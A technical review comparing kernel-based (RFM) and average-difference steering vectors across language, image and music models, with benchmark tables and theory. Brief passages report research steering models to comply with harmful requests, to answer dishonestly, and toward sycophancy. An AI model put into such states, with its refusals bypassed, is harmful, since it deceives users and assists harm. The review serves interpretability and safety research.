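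The experimenter runs the procedure separately at each layer, then adds each layer's vector to that layer's output. Wang and colleagues also use this method to steer image models, and Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) use it to steer a music model in *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*.

### Data, tuning and cost

Davarmanesh and colleagues use 400 general statements per concept, such as "Life is what you make of it". They ask the model for its thoughts on each one, and in half of the prompts they add a prefix that activates the concept, for example an instruction to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. They label the prefixed prompts 1 and the others 0.

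Belkin and Radhakrishnan led the team that published RFM steering in *Science* in February 2026. They needed fewer than 500 training examples and under a minute on one A100 graphics processor to find a concept and steer towards it, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*. To tune the method, they held back a fifth of the training examples, up to 256, and tried six kernel bandwidths from 0.2 to 1,000 and five ridge penalties from 0.001 to 10, with eight rounds of the loop. That makes up to 240 fits per layer, but each is quick with so few examples. They left out the constant term because including it made steering worse.

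One can choose the RFM's bandwidth and penalty by testing how well it predicts the labels of held-back examples. This requires no steered text, but it selects for prediction rather than steering.

When each activation has 4,096 numbers, the AGOP has nearly 17 million entries, so building it could take a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues avoid this by stacking the n gradients as the rows of a matrix R. The AGOP is RᵀR/n, and RRᵀ/n has the same non-zero eigenvalues but is much smaller, with only 160,000 entries for 400 examples. If a is an eigenvector of the smaller matrix, then Rᵀa is the corresponding eigenvector of the AGOP.

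Preparation for four image classes took Wang and colleagues about 25 minutes on an A100, including 15 minutes to record activations. Any method that learns from activations, including the average difference, needs this recording step. Applying an RFM vector to a language model then takes the same compute as applying any other fixed vector.

Unlike an RFM, an average difference has no bandwidth, penalty or number of rounds to tune, so there are fewer ways for it to go wrong. Pasternak tested RFMs on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The RFMs performed worse than neural networks when some training labels were wrong or some kinds of example were much rarer than others. Transforming the training labels closed some or all of the gap. Arithmetic problems are very different from a language model's activations, but wrong labels could plausibly cause trouble in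 steering too. A prefix about fear of marriage may barely affect the activations for some statements, yet the label is 1 for all of them. Davarmanesh and colleagues replace the 0s and 1s with graded labels for this reason.

### From a nonlinear predictor to a fixed vector

If the predictor is linear, the RFM machinery has nothing to add. The gradient of f(x) = wᵀx + b is w at every point, so the AGOP is

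G = (1/n)(wwᵀ + … + wwᵀ) = wwᵀ.

Multiplying this matrix by w gives wwᵀw = |w|²w, so w is an eigenvector with eigenvalue |w|². Any direction perpendicular to w has eigenvalue 0. The top eigenvector is therefore w rescaled to length 1, the same steering vector the linear probe would give.

A nonlinear predictor can also yield a single direction. Suppose the prediction depends on the activation only through its projection onto one direction u, rising steeply in the middle and levelling off at both ends. The gradient varies in size from point to point but always lies along u, so the top eigenvector is u whatever the shape of the curve. This is the most favourable case for RFM steering, because the predictor can fit the curve and the vector still gives the only direction the prediction depends on.

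In other cases, such as the irony example, the AGOP has no single top direction. Let x₁ be +1 for positive wording and −1 for negative wording, and define x₂ the same way for attitude. The function f = −x₁x₂ equals 1 for ironic texts and −1 for sincere ones. Its gradient is (−x₂, −x₁), and averaging the outer products over the four combinations gives the identity matrix. The matrix correctly shows that both features matter, but every direction has the same eigenvalue. No fixed vector could make every text more ironic. Making the wording more positive turns a sincere complaint into an ironic one, but it also turns ironic criticism of something the writer likes into sincere praise.

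RFM is nonlinear only in how it finds the vector. The Fields Institute's *Feature learning, alignment and the linear representation hypothesis*, an abstract for a talk on the method, describes the steering step as "adding a multiple of fixed vectors". As in activation addition, the added vector has the same direction for every prompt, so any advantage over a linear probe or an average difference must come from a better v.

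### Where the classifier direction departs from the average difference

In two dimensions, suppose that activations without the concept centre on (0, 0) and activations with it centre on (2, 2). The mean difference is δ = (2, 2). Within both groups, the variance is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation between them, so the shared covariance matrix is Σ = diag(4, 1). If both groups follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the direction that best separates them is

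Σ⁻¹δ = (2/4, 2/1) = (0.5, 2).

The groups are equally far apart on both axes, but a gap of 2 is only one standard deviation on the first axis and two on the second. The second axis is therefore better evidence of which group an activation belongs to, and a good classifier relies on it more. The cosine similarity between the two directions is

(2 × 0.5 + 2 × 2) / (√8 × √4.25) ≈ 0.86,

which corresponds to an angle of about 31 degrees.

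Wang and colleagues prove the general version. When two equally common groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two groups' probabilities) are a linear function of the activation, with gradient Σ⁻¹δ. Their AGOP therefore has only one non-zero eigenvalue, whose eigenvector points along Σ⁻¹δ. In the example, an ideal RFM and an ideal logistic probe would both return (0.5, 2), scaled to length 1.

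In that setting, RFM can beat a linear probe only by estimating the same direction more accurately from limited data. The two methods can estimate different things only if the data has structure that the model leaves out. For instance, if the groups have different covariances, the log-odds function is nonlinear and its gradient varies from point to point.

Wang and colleagues studied how the direction changes when they add noise to the data, as image generators do during training. With noise of variance σ² in every direction, it becomes (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹δ. For σ² = 5, the example gives (2/9, 2/6), and the cosine with the mean difference rises to 0.98. A ridge penalty has the same effect on linear regression, because it also adds a constant to every variance. With a weak penalty, the regression gives the classifier direction that a probe finds, and with a very strong one it gives nearly the mean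 difference. Tuning the penalty for predictive accuracy therefore also determines where the steering vector lies between the two.

### Predicting a concept and producing it

It isn't obvious which end of the scale is better for steering, because the direction that best predicts a concept may not be the one that best produces it. The same problem arises in neuroscience, where researchers train classifiers on brain recordings to learn which signals reflect a mental process. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that a classifier can give its largest weight to a measurement that contains no signal.

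*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a study of brain connectivity, gives a simple example. One measurement equals the quantity of interest minus some noise, and another equals the noise alone. Their sum predicts the quantity perfectly, so the best predictor weights them equally, even though the second is unrelated to the quantity. If the two measurements were coordinates of an activation, the probe's steering vector would be (1, 1), which would change the noise as much as the signal. The average difference would instead be (1, 0).

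To correct this, Haufe and colleagues multiply the weights by the covariance of the data, which turns a rule for detecting the signal into a description of how the signal appears in the measurements. In the two-dimensional example, multiplying the within-group covariance by the classifier direction gives diag(4, 1)(0.5, 2) = (2, 2), the mean difference. This holds whenever two groups share a covariance matrix, because ΣΣ⁻¹δ = δ. On this view, the mean difference is already the right vector for producing the concept, and training a classifier moves away from it.

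The two pushes also end in different places. Starting from (0, 0), adding δ leads to (2, 2), the centre of the activations that have the concept, and raises the log-odds by 5. A push along the classifier direction raises the log-odds by the same amount and is 14% shorter, but it ends away from the centre, at about (0.59, 2.35), because it changes the second coordinate, which is more useful for detection, much more than the first. The later layers may respond less predictably to an activation that is typical of neither group.

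Nora Belrose argued more formally for the average difference in a 2023 post for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Suppose the model's own score for the concept is βᵀh plus a constant, with β unknown, and the experimenter's labels may not match the model's concept exactly. Belrose assumes only that the model's score predicts the labels better than any constant guess. It follows that βᵀδ is positive, so pushing along the average difference δ always raises the model's score. For every other direction, some β satisfies the assumption but makes the push lower the score.

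The classifier direction (0.5, 2) is one of those other directions. If β is a positive multiple of (3, −1), pushing along δ raises the model's score in proportion to 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4. Pushing along the classifier direction changes the score in proportion to 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 2 = −0.5, which lowers it, even though this direction separates the two groups better than δ does.

This result explains why average differences are hard to beat when little is known about the model. However, it is a worst-case guarantee that the score moves in the right direction. The change may be small, and the guarantee doesn't cover side effects. The same post shows that if β is known, the most effective push of a given length is along β. A probe that matched how the model reads the concept would therefore work better than the average difference. The disagreement is about how close real probes come to β, which their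 accuracy on labelled texts doesn't measure.

Causal tests, in which researchers change the activations and observe the model's output, give more direct evidence. EleutherAI's post cites Sam Marks and Max Tegmark, who changed transformers' behaviour by adding vectors along the average difference. However, their result doesn't show that a classifier direction would do worse.

The best argument in reply for RFM is that a predictor's direction can be less affected by confounds. In the earlier example, 90% of the cheerful texts were recipes, compared with 20% of the neutral ones. Suppose the cheerfulness vector has length 1, the recipe vector has length 3 and is at right angles to it, and all other variation has a variance of 0.1 in every direction. The average difference is then (1, 2.1), which is mostly recipes. But both groups mix recipes with other texts, which raises the variance along the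 recipe axis to about 1.2. With plenty of data, linear regression divides each entry of the average difference by the variance along that axis and returns a direction close to (10, 1.7). This is mostly cheerfulness, so the predictor's direction is much better for producing the concept in this case.

Prediction therefore helps when the predictor down-weights a topic that varies within both groups, which removes a confound, but not when it gives weight to a noisy coordinate to cancel noise elsewhere, which adds something irrelevant to the push. It also doesn't help when the confound is complete. If every cheerful text were a recipe and no neutral text were, topic would not vary within either group, and both methods would push three times as hard towards recipes as towards cheerfulness. In an image experiment in the 2022 paper that introduced RFM, accuracy improved because the machine learned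 the pixels of a star that revealed the class. Wang and colleagues had a less extreme confound in their photographs of faces, where 97% of the blond people were women. They warn that a direction for blond hair can therefore also encode gender.

Another argument for RFM is based on how neural networks learn. According to the Neural Feature Ansatz, a conjecture with experimental support, the matrix WᵀW formed from a trained layer's weights closely tracks the AGOP of the network with respect to that layer's input. If so, the AGOP identifies the directions to which the network is sensitive. However, the conjecture concerns gradients of the network's own output, whereas RFM steering uses gradients of a separate predictor trained on the experimenter's labels. The two would agree only if the predictor had learned to detect the concept in the same way as the network, which is in dispute. *The Features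 at Convergence Theorem* derives an alternative to the Ansatz from first principles.

Belkin, Radhakrishnan and their co-authors support RFM mainly with experiments, in which its vectors often steer better than average differences. They accept that, in theory, a vector that detects a concept well may not steer well. For example, a predictor could tell English from Chinese text by the characters alone, without finding anything useful for translation. Yet when they added the vector that separates the two languages, Llama 3.1 8B answered English questions in Mandarin. They have not yet explained why directions learned for detection can also steer, and they consider this an open problem.

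## Kernel-based vectors tested against average differences

Theory does not settle whether a direction learned by a predictor steers better than an average difference, so the case for RFM depends on experiments. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), who first steered language models with RFM, ran the earliest ones. *Aggregate and conquer* compared RFM vectors with those from four other methods, mainly on translation. The final version, published in *Science* as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, extended the work to 512 concepts.

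### The 512-concept benchmark

The concepts belong to five classes of roughly 100 each: fears, such as a fear of bacteria; topophiles, or people who love a particular place, such as Copenhagen; personas, such as Albert Einstein; experts, such as number theorists; and moods, such as overjoyed. According to Davarmanesh and colleagues, who reused the benchmark, the experimenter asks the steered model five questions, which differ by class. For fears, one of them is "What is the scariest thing in the world?", with an instruction to answer in 20 words or less. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then scores each answer 1 if it shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't.

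The experimenter asks each question with several coefficients and keeps the highest score. A concept's score is the average over its five questions. The benchmark's percentages are therefore the share of questions for which at least one coefficient worked, although Davarmanesh and colleagues describe them as the share of concepts they steered successfully.

Keeping only the best answer raises every method's score. Suppose a vector has a 20% chance of success at each of six coefficients, and the attempts are independent. It would score 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. Real attempts with neighbouring coefficients aren't independent, so the inflation is smaller, but anyone who must choose one coefficient in advance can still expect a lower success rate. The answers are also too short to show whether the model would stay coherent for a page.

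### Five ways of finding the vector

Davarmanesh and colleagues compared five extraction methods on Llama 3.1 8B. All five used the same training prompts, and the methods that learn from labels used only the labels 1 and 0. Every vector had length 1, so a given coefficient moved the activations equally far whichever method produced the vector. The researchers steered every layer except the first and tried six coefficients from 0.55 to 0.8.

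The table gives the average score over the five classes. The first column uses activations from the token that Beaglehole and colleagues used, a formatting marker near the end of the prompt. For the second, a rule based on attention chose the token at each layer.

| Method | Original token | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 49.3% | 78.2% |
| Average difference | 42.1% | 74.4% |
| Principal component | 40.9% | 73.8% |
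| Logistic regression | 44.6% | 69.7% |
| Linear regression | 40.2% | 50.8% |

RFM came first in both columns, ahead of the average difference by 7.2 points with the original token and by 3.8 with the token chosen by attention. Switching to the token chosen by attention raised the average difference's score by 32 points, putting it about 25 points above RFM with the original token. Davarmanesh and colleagues tried six ways of choosing the token. RFM's largest lead over the average difference was 11.9 points, and in one case the average difference was ahead by 0.1.

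Most of the 3.8 points come from the experts class, where RFM scored 78.6% and the average difference 61.0%. The two were within three points on each of the other four classes, and the average difference led on fears, 75.6% to 72.7%. It also led on experts, 43.7% to 33.9%, when the activations came from the last token of the prompt.

RFM's main theoretical advantage is that it can discount a confound that varies within both groups of examples. The benchmark barely tests this, because only the positive prompts begin with an instruction that activates the concept. Following such an instruction is therefore completely confounded with the concept, and neither method can separate them. RFM might do better on naturally collected texts, where confounds are usually partial.

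The principal component was within 1.2 points of the average difference for every choice of token, which suggests that the differences between positive and negative examples mostly point in the same direction.

Linear regression did surprisingly badly. With the token chosen by attention, it scored 34.1% on fears, less than half the score of the average-difference method. This fits the warning from neuroscience that a direction can be good for detecting something but bad for producing it. But RFM also finds its direction by learning to detect the concept, and it did better than any other method, so the warning can't apply equally to all predictors.

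Better detection probably doesn't explain the steering gap between RFM and linear regression, because the two methods seem to detect about equally well. Beaglehole and colleagues also used activations from Llama 3.1 8B to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They compared the best single-layer detector of each kind on four data sets. RFM was 0.4 percentage points less accurate than linear regression on one and 1.3 to 3.4 points more accurate on the other three. The comparison is loose because hallucination isn't one of the 512 concepts.

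The design may favour RFM because the coefficients came from the earlier RFM study. The largest was 0.8, so a vector that needed 1.0 would seem not to work. Using equal distances is fair in one sense, but the best distance might differ between methods.

### Translation, ambiguous names and star ratings

The first version of the *Science* paper directly compares the methods on more practical tasks. For translation, Beaglehole and colleagues asked a model for another version of an English sentence with the same meaning, and relied on the vector to change the language. They used 100 sentences, three target languages (Mandarin, German and Spanish) and two models (Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B). GPT-4o rated each translation from 1 to 4, where 4 means that it preserves the original meaning.

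All five methods averaged between 3.75 and 3.95 in every combination of model and language. RFM and the average difference were never more than 0.02 apart. Since nearly every translation earned close to full marks, the test couldn't have revealed much difference between the vectors.

The methods differed more at turning Python programs into JavaScript. The experimenters trained them on 300 programming problems and asked the model only for a different program with the same function. GPT-4o rated the results on a five-point scale. RFM scored highest overall, and the three methods that train a predictor (RFM, linear regression and logistic regression) beat the average difference and the principal component. The principal component produced no valid translations.

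To check GPT-4o's grading, Beaglehole and colleagues ran 15 randomly selected programs that had received full marks. Fourteen worked and passed at least five test cases, and the other passed after they removed one extra bracket. This makes the high ratings believable, but it doesn't test whether GPT-4o marked any good translations too low.

They also tried to control which person a model means by "Newton": Isaac Newton, the physicist, or Cam Newton, the American football player. The training sentences came from the two men's Wikipedia articles. When they added the Cam Newton vector and asked what Newton is known for, the three methods gave different results:

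- With the RFM vector, the model described a career in football.
- With the principal component, it described a basketball champion.
- With linear regression, it credited Newton with both the laws of motion and the first baseball.

The RFM answers also contained mistakes. With the Isaac Newton vector, the model said "Cam Newton" was born in 1646, three years too late for Isaac. These examples suggest that the RFM vector was more specific, but there are only a few of them, and none uses an average difference vector.

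RFM has a clearer advantage when the training labels form a scale. An average difference needs two groups, so star ratings would have to be split into "good" and "bad", which discards the rest of the information. Beaglehole and colleagues trained RFM to predict the ratings, from 1 to 5, of Amazon reviews of household appliances. They then asked the models to review average versions of 100 items while they varied the coefficient. The ratings in the steered reviews passed through intermediate values between very bad and very good. The vector also worked on other subjects, including a Harry Potter film and a student's poor homework. However, linear regression can use graded labels too, so this experiment doesn't show that a kernel machine is necessary.

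### Larger models, other languages and combined concepts

According to UC San Diego, the *Science* team found that newer and larger models were more steerable. The final version also reports that a concept vector found with prompts in one language can steer text in another. If both findings hold generally, they are encouraging for steering, but they don't favour RFM in particular, because an average difference computed in a large multilingual model might transfer just as well.

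To steer towards two concepts at once, Beaglehole and colleagues add a weighted sum of their vectors at every layer. For poetry and dishonesty, the intervention was

h' = h + 0.4(1.2p + 1.0d),

where p is the poetry vector and d the dishonesty vector. The push is therefore 0.48 along p and 0.40 along d. If the two vectors overlap, each concept also receives part of the push meant for the other. With a cosine similarity of 0.5, for instance, the projection on the poetry vector would rise by 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.68, which is why the weights may need tuning for each combination.

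The steered model gave dishonest answers in verse. In other examples, Beaglehole and colleagues combined Shakespearean English with a vector that made the model comply with harmful requests. They point out that two earlier studies had failed to steer with sums of vectors at the same layer. It's not clear that their sums worked because of RFM, since they didn't try sums of average differences in the same set-up. Those might also have worked if added at every layer.

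### Eleven tasks with a fixed coefficient

The least favourable result for RFM comes from its own developers. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* compares RFM, logistic regression and the average difference on 11 tasks and four models. The tasks include solving mathematics problems step by step, writing C++ code, translating from English, and expressing positive sentiment. The prompts don't ask for the target behaviour, so the vector has to produce it.

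The experimenters learned most of the vectors from 200 labelled prompts. For each task, they used ten further examples to choose one coefficient, applied it at every layer, and tested the model on 50 new prompts with replies of up to 1,024 tokens. Depending on the task, they scored the replies by exact match or had GPT-5 mini, another OpenAI model, grade them. The table gives average accuracy over the 11 tasks, in percent, and the last column averages across the four models.

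| Vector | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 51.3 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 65.1 | 66.2 |
| Logistic regression | 55.1 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 66.3 | 68.0 |
| Average difference | 46.8 | 75.9 | 74.6 | 69.0 | 66.6 |

The average difference beat RFM on three of the four models, and logistic regression beat RFM on all four. With 550 test prompts per model, the sampling error on each figure is about two points, so these results don't show that RFM is worse. But if RFM had a large general advantage, it should have appeared here. RFM did about as well as the average difference, even though RFM fits a kernel machine repeatedly at every layer and the average difference needs no training.

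These figures also give only limited support to the claim that larger models are easier to steer. RFM's accuracy rose by 22.5 points from the Llama model with one billion parameters to the one with eight billion, but by only 0.6 points from eight billion to 70 billion. Part of the first increase is probably due to the larger model's greater ability rather than easier steering, since a very small model may start a step-by-step solution as intended and still get the answer wrong.

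RFM led on the 512 concepts but not on the 11 tasks, possibly because the tasks and the amounts of training data differ, or because of how the experimenters chose the coefficient. On the 512 concepts, they kept the best coefficient for each question after seeing the answers, whereas on the 11 tasks one coefficient had to work for every prompt. RFM vectors may be better directions that need a more carefully chosen coefficient. Consistent with this, when the same study let the coefficient vary with the context, RFM beat the average difference on all four models, by 0.3 to 6.1 points. Someone who plans to use a single fixed coefficient therefore has little reason to expect a gain from RFM.

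### Image and music generators

The largest reported gap is in image generation. Wang and colleagues steered a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They measured top-1 accuracy, the share of generated images for which an image classifier's first guess is the intended class. On one target, RFM reached 30.5% and difference-in-means reached 6.2%.

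A nearly fivefold difference is unlikely to be measurement noise, but it concerns only one target and may not come entirely from a better single direction. Wang and colleagues sometimes combine up to five eigenvectors of the AGOP, while an average difference gives only one vector. In their Gaussian analysis, noise brings the two methods' directions closer together. If that holds for real images, most of RFM's benefit would have to come from the later steps, when less noise remains.

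Zhao and colleagues developed MusicRFM, which steers MusicGen, a model that generates music from a written description. They train RFM predictors to recognise attributes such as notes and chords from the activations, then add the resulting directions while the model generates. Steering raised the accuracy of producing a chosen note from 0.23 to 0.82, while the score for how well the music matched the description stayed within about 0.02 of its value without steering. MusicRFM can also vary the steering strength during a piece and steer several attributes together.

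The music results show that RFM vectors work in a network that doesn't produce text. But the only baseline is no steering, so the results don't show whether an average difference would have raised the accuracy as much.

### Side effects and independent tests

These experiments don't show whether RFM vectors cause fewer side effects than average differences in language models. On the 512 concepts, the grader looked only for the concept. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* tests models steered towards one task on all 11 tasks, but only with RFM vectors.

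A vector with less irrelevant content should disturb other abilities less, so RFM could be the better choice even where the two methods steer equally well. Testing this would require adjusting the two coefficients until both vectors steer equally strongly, then comparing how much each one impairs other abilities.

Every study with RFM experiments shares at least one author with the *Science* paper: Radhakrishnan for the comparison of five extraction methods, Belkin for the image experiments, Beaglehole for the music experiments, and all three for the 11 tasks. These researchers have published unfavourable results as well as favourable ones, which is reassuring. But people who know a method well tend to choose prompts, layers and coefficients that suit it, even when they intend to treat all methods equally.

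An independent comparison would help, but the large independent benchmark on which prompting beat every existing steering method includes difference-in-means and not RFM. Researchers with no stake in difference-in-means have therefore tested it, while the evidence for RFM's lead, where it has one, still comes from its developers' own experiments.

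## Choosing the tokens, labels and layers

Two studies can use the same extraction method on the same model and get different steering results. Before extracting the vectors, the experimenter has to choose which token's activation to record and how to label each example, and afterwards which layers to steer. Davarmanesh and colleagues changed only the token and the labels for RFM on Llama 3.1 8B, and its score on the 512-concept benchmark rose from 49.3% to 94.8%. Switching between RFM and the average difference never changed the score on that benchmark by nearly as much.

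### Which token to read

Most extraction methods use the activation of only one token per prompt. In a chat model, formatting tokens mark who is speaking. The benchmark's prompts for Llama all end with the same four formatting tokens: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a newline. Because these tokens never change, any difference between their activations must come from the text before them.

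The table gives RFM's score for each class of concept. In the first four rows, the experimenters read the same token at every layer.

| Token | Fears | Topophiles | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
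| Newline | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

Steering works better with the opening marker for fears and the closing marker for moods. Moving from the opening marker to the closing marker lowers the score for fears from 74.5% to 10.3% but raises the score for moods from 72.5% to 99.0%. With the average difference, the score also falls for fears, from 72.5% to 5.9%, and rises for moods, from 53.9% to 97.1%. Beaglehole and colleagues read the closing marker throughout, so most fears looked unsteerable in their set-up. Davarmanesh and colleagues don't explain why the two classes differ.

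The best token position to read can vary between models because they use different numbers of formatting tokens (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026). Some researchers avoid choosing a single token. *SYNC* (2026) averages the activations over a whole response, on the grounds that no single token carries a persona. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) pairs each activation from the positive examples with the most similar one from the negative examples and takes their difference. If both come from similar words, this mostly removes the word's contribution and leaves the difference in context. Both methods need sample responses, whereas reading a formatting token needs only prompts.

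### Choosing the token by attention

Choosing one of four candidate tokens at each of 32 layers gives 4³² combinations, too many to test. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead use attention weights to choose the tokens. In an attention layer, each token receives a mixture of information from itself and earlier tokens, and the weights in the mixture sum to 1. If the newline's weights on the prefix "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" add up to 0.3, that prefix accounts for 30% of the newline's total attention weight.

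At each layer, the method picks the token t with the largest value of

maxₚ Σⱼ Aₜⱼ(p),

where Aₜⱼ(p) is token t's attention weight on the j-th token of the prefix in prompt p. For each candidate, the experimenter adds up the weights on the prefix in every prefixed prompt and keeps the highest total. The candidate with the highest total supplies the activations for that layer. This requires no steered text.

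The attention rule raised RFM's score from 49.3% to 78.2%, but some of that gain reflects a poor starting point. The opening marker alone gives 61.3%, and the best fixed token for each class would average 73.5%. The rule's remaining advantage of nearly five points comes entirely from the experts class. Its main benefit is sparing the experimenter from generating and grading text to find the right token for each class.

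When Davarmanesh and colleagues averaged the attention totals over prompts instead of taking the highest, the score fell to 73.1%, almost entirely because the score for topophiles dropped from 77.9% to 52.7%. They also tried choosing the token whose activation changed most when they added the prefix, which helped less. Activations can change for reasons unrelated to the concept, such as the prefix shifting every later token to a new position.

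### Graded labels instead of yes or no

Davarmanesh and colleagues use soft labels because a prefix affects some prompts more than others. For example, "Take on the role of someone who is afraid of snakes" should clearly change the answer to "What is your greatest fear?", but it may not change the answer to "What color is the sky?" With the prefix, both prompts would get a hard label of 1. A soft label is instead the chosen token's total attention to the prefix, and prompts without a prefix still get 0. If the totals were 0.40 for the first question and 0.05 for the second, the predictor would no longer treat the question about the sky as a full example of fear.

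On Llama 3.1 8B, replacing hard labels with soft ones raised RFM's score from 78.2% to 94.8% and linear regression's from 50.8% to 83.5%, so linear regression with soft labels beat RFM with hard ones. The soft-label runs also used larger coefficients, up to 1.0 instead of 0.8, but RFM with hard labels still averaged about 78% when rerun with the same range. In that rerun, its score for topophiles fell from 78% to 73%. Scores are based only on the best answer across coefficients, so trying more coefficients can't lower them, and a gap of a few points within one class may just be variation between runs.

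The results for larger models are less consistent:

| Model | Training prompts | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 400 | 83.0% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,200 | 83.4% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 400 | 74.7% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,200 | 72.1% | 85.9% |

Soft labels made Llama 3.1 70B about ten points worse with 400 prompts and barely better with 1,200. They helped Llama 3.3 70B with both amounts of data. Soft labels may need more data on some models, so it is worth testing them before relying on them.

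The ordinary average difference can't use soft labels, but it could be adapted by multiplying each activation by its label minus the average label and summing the results. With labels of 0 and 1, this gives a vector in the same direction as the ordinary average difference. Davarmanesh and colleagues didn't try this, so there is no average-difference result to compare with RFM's 94.8%. The fair comparison is the one with hard labels, 78.2% against 74.4%.

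### Choosing layers with a permutation test

The last part of the method ranks layers by whether the chosen token's attention to the prefix is higher than chance would explain. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights. For one head and one prefixed prompt, the test works as follows:

1. Add up the chosen token's attention weights on the prefix.
2. Shuffle the token's weights among the earlier positions and add up those that land on the prefix. The shuffle leaves out the token's weight on itself and its weight on the first token of the prompt, which tends to be large whatever the text.
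3. Repeat the shuffle 500 times and find the share of shuffles whose total is at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.
4. Count the attention as significant if the p-value meets a threshold of 0.01.

For instance, if 3 of the 500 shuffles match or exceed the real total, the p-value is 0.006 and the result counts as significant. The layer's concept enrichment score is the average number of significant results across heads and prompts. A high score shows that the token attends heavily to the prefix, but the concept may not be the reason, since any instruction to play a role might attract attention.

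To check the ranking, Davarmanesh and colleagues took 25 concepts and steered either the k highest-scoring layers or the k lowest-scoring ones, for every possible k. Steering the high-scoring layers worked for far more concepts. However, Llama 3.1 8B did best when they steered every layer except the first. Llama 3.3 70B did best with about 70 of its 80 layers steered, though steering about half of them worked nearly as well. The 94.8% result also came from steering layers 2 to 32, so layer selection contributed nothing to it. The enrichment score is more useful to someone who wants to steer fewer layers.

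### One layer or nearly all

Steering many layers also worked better in other studies. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained vectors to imitate the changes that a steering prompt makes to activations, then added them at a constant strength. On AxBench's scale of 0 to 2, steering all layers instead of one raised the score from 0.31 to 0.78 on Gemma 2 2B and from 0.90 to 1.05 on Gemma 2 9B. They also steered Llama 3.2 3B towards three undesirable traits, including sycophancy, and adjusted the strength until the text was as coherent as text from a prompted model. At this matched coherence, the trait score was 57.4 out of 100 with one layer and 95.8 with all layers.

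Yang and colleagues tested a version of this method that varies the push from token to token. On Gemma 2 2B, steering all layers raised the concept score by 1.31 points and lowered fluency by 0.07, while steering one layer raised the concept score by 0.78 and lowered fluency by 0.38. This may be because later layers can compensate for a change made earlier, which is the reason *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) gives for steering every layer.

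These all-layer vectors were easier to combine than average differences because they were trained together. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) computed an average difference separately at each layer of Llama 3 8B. For one trait, a desire to create allies, the model's probability of giving the matching answer was 81.2% without steering and 90.3% with the best single layer. Steering the two best layers gave 89.2%, and adding a third at the same coefficient lowered the probability to 80.6%, slightly below the level without steering.

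Steering at more layers increases the total change to the activations. In the middle layers, where steering worked best, the vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.65. Three equally long vectors with that similarity add up to about 2.6 times the length of one, ignoring how the layers in between change them. The coefficient therefore needs retuning whenever the number of layers changes.

The best layers also vary between inputs. When Nelwan and Wicaksono used a predictor to pick three layers for each question, the probability for the same trait reached 97.1%. Most of the benefit came from separating questions where the trait called for "yes" from those where it called for "no". Using a different fixed set of layers for each group matched or beat the predictor in most comparisons.

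### Where the useful layers lie

The useful layers differ between models, according to the concept enrichment scores of Davarmanesh and colleagues. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores are highest in layers 5 to 20 and near zero at both ends of the network. In Llama 3.3 70B, they are highest in the earlier part of the network, with a second peak at layers 65 to 75 for topophiles and personas. In Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, they are highest towards the end. Steering the middle layers is therefore a reasonable first guess for a small model but a poor rule for a large one.

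Direct tests of steering also find large differences between layers. *Steering at the Source* (2026) added vectors to the outputs of individual attention layers and found strong effects on personality traits only at layer 14 in a Llama model and layer 20 in a Qwen model (layer 19 for hallucination). *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) took its vectors from a dictionary trained on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B but got better text by adding them at layer 33. The experimenters chose layer 33 after seeing the results, so this is weak evidence.

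The layer where a probe detects a concept most accurately may not be the best layer to steer. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token at a time. In MDLM, probes were most accurate at layer 8, but steering was strongest at layers 5 to 7. In SEDD, which has the same architecture but a different training objective, steering at layers 8 to 10 was more than twice as strong as at layers 5 to 7. The best layers to steer therefore can't be predicted from a model's architecture alone.

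*TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for choosing layers while keeping the average-difference vectors the same. It measured how likely Qwen2.5 3B was to give answers matching six personality traits. The unsteered model averaged 64.3%. Steering the three layers where the two groups of activations were easiest to separate lowered the average to 56.4%, worse than choosing layers at random (61.6%). The paper's own rule raised it to 79.7%. On Qwen2.5 7B, however, every rule scored within a percentage point of the unsteered model.

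Nguyen and colleagues' successful rule was to choose layers where the differences between paired examples pointed in widely varying directions. This is surprising because Braun found that steering works best when those differences agree. Both findings could be right, since Braun compared behaviours and Nguyen and colleagues compared layers. But choosing a layer by agreement alone would be risky.

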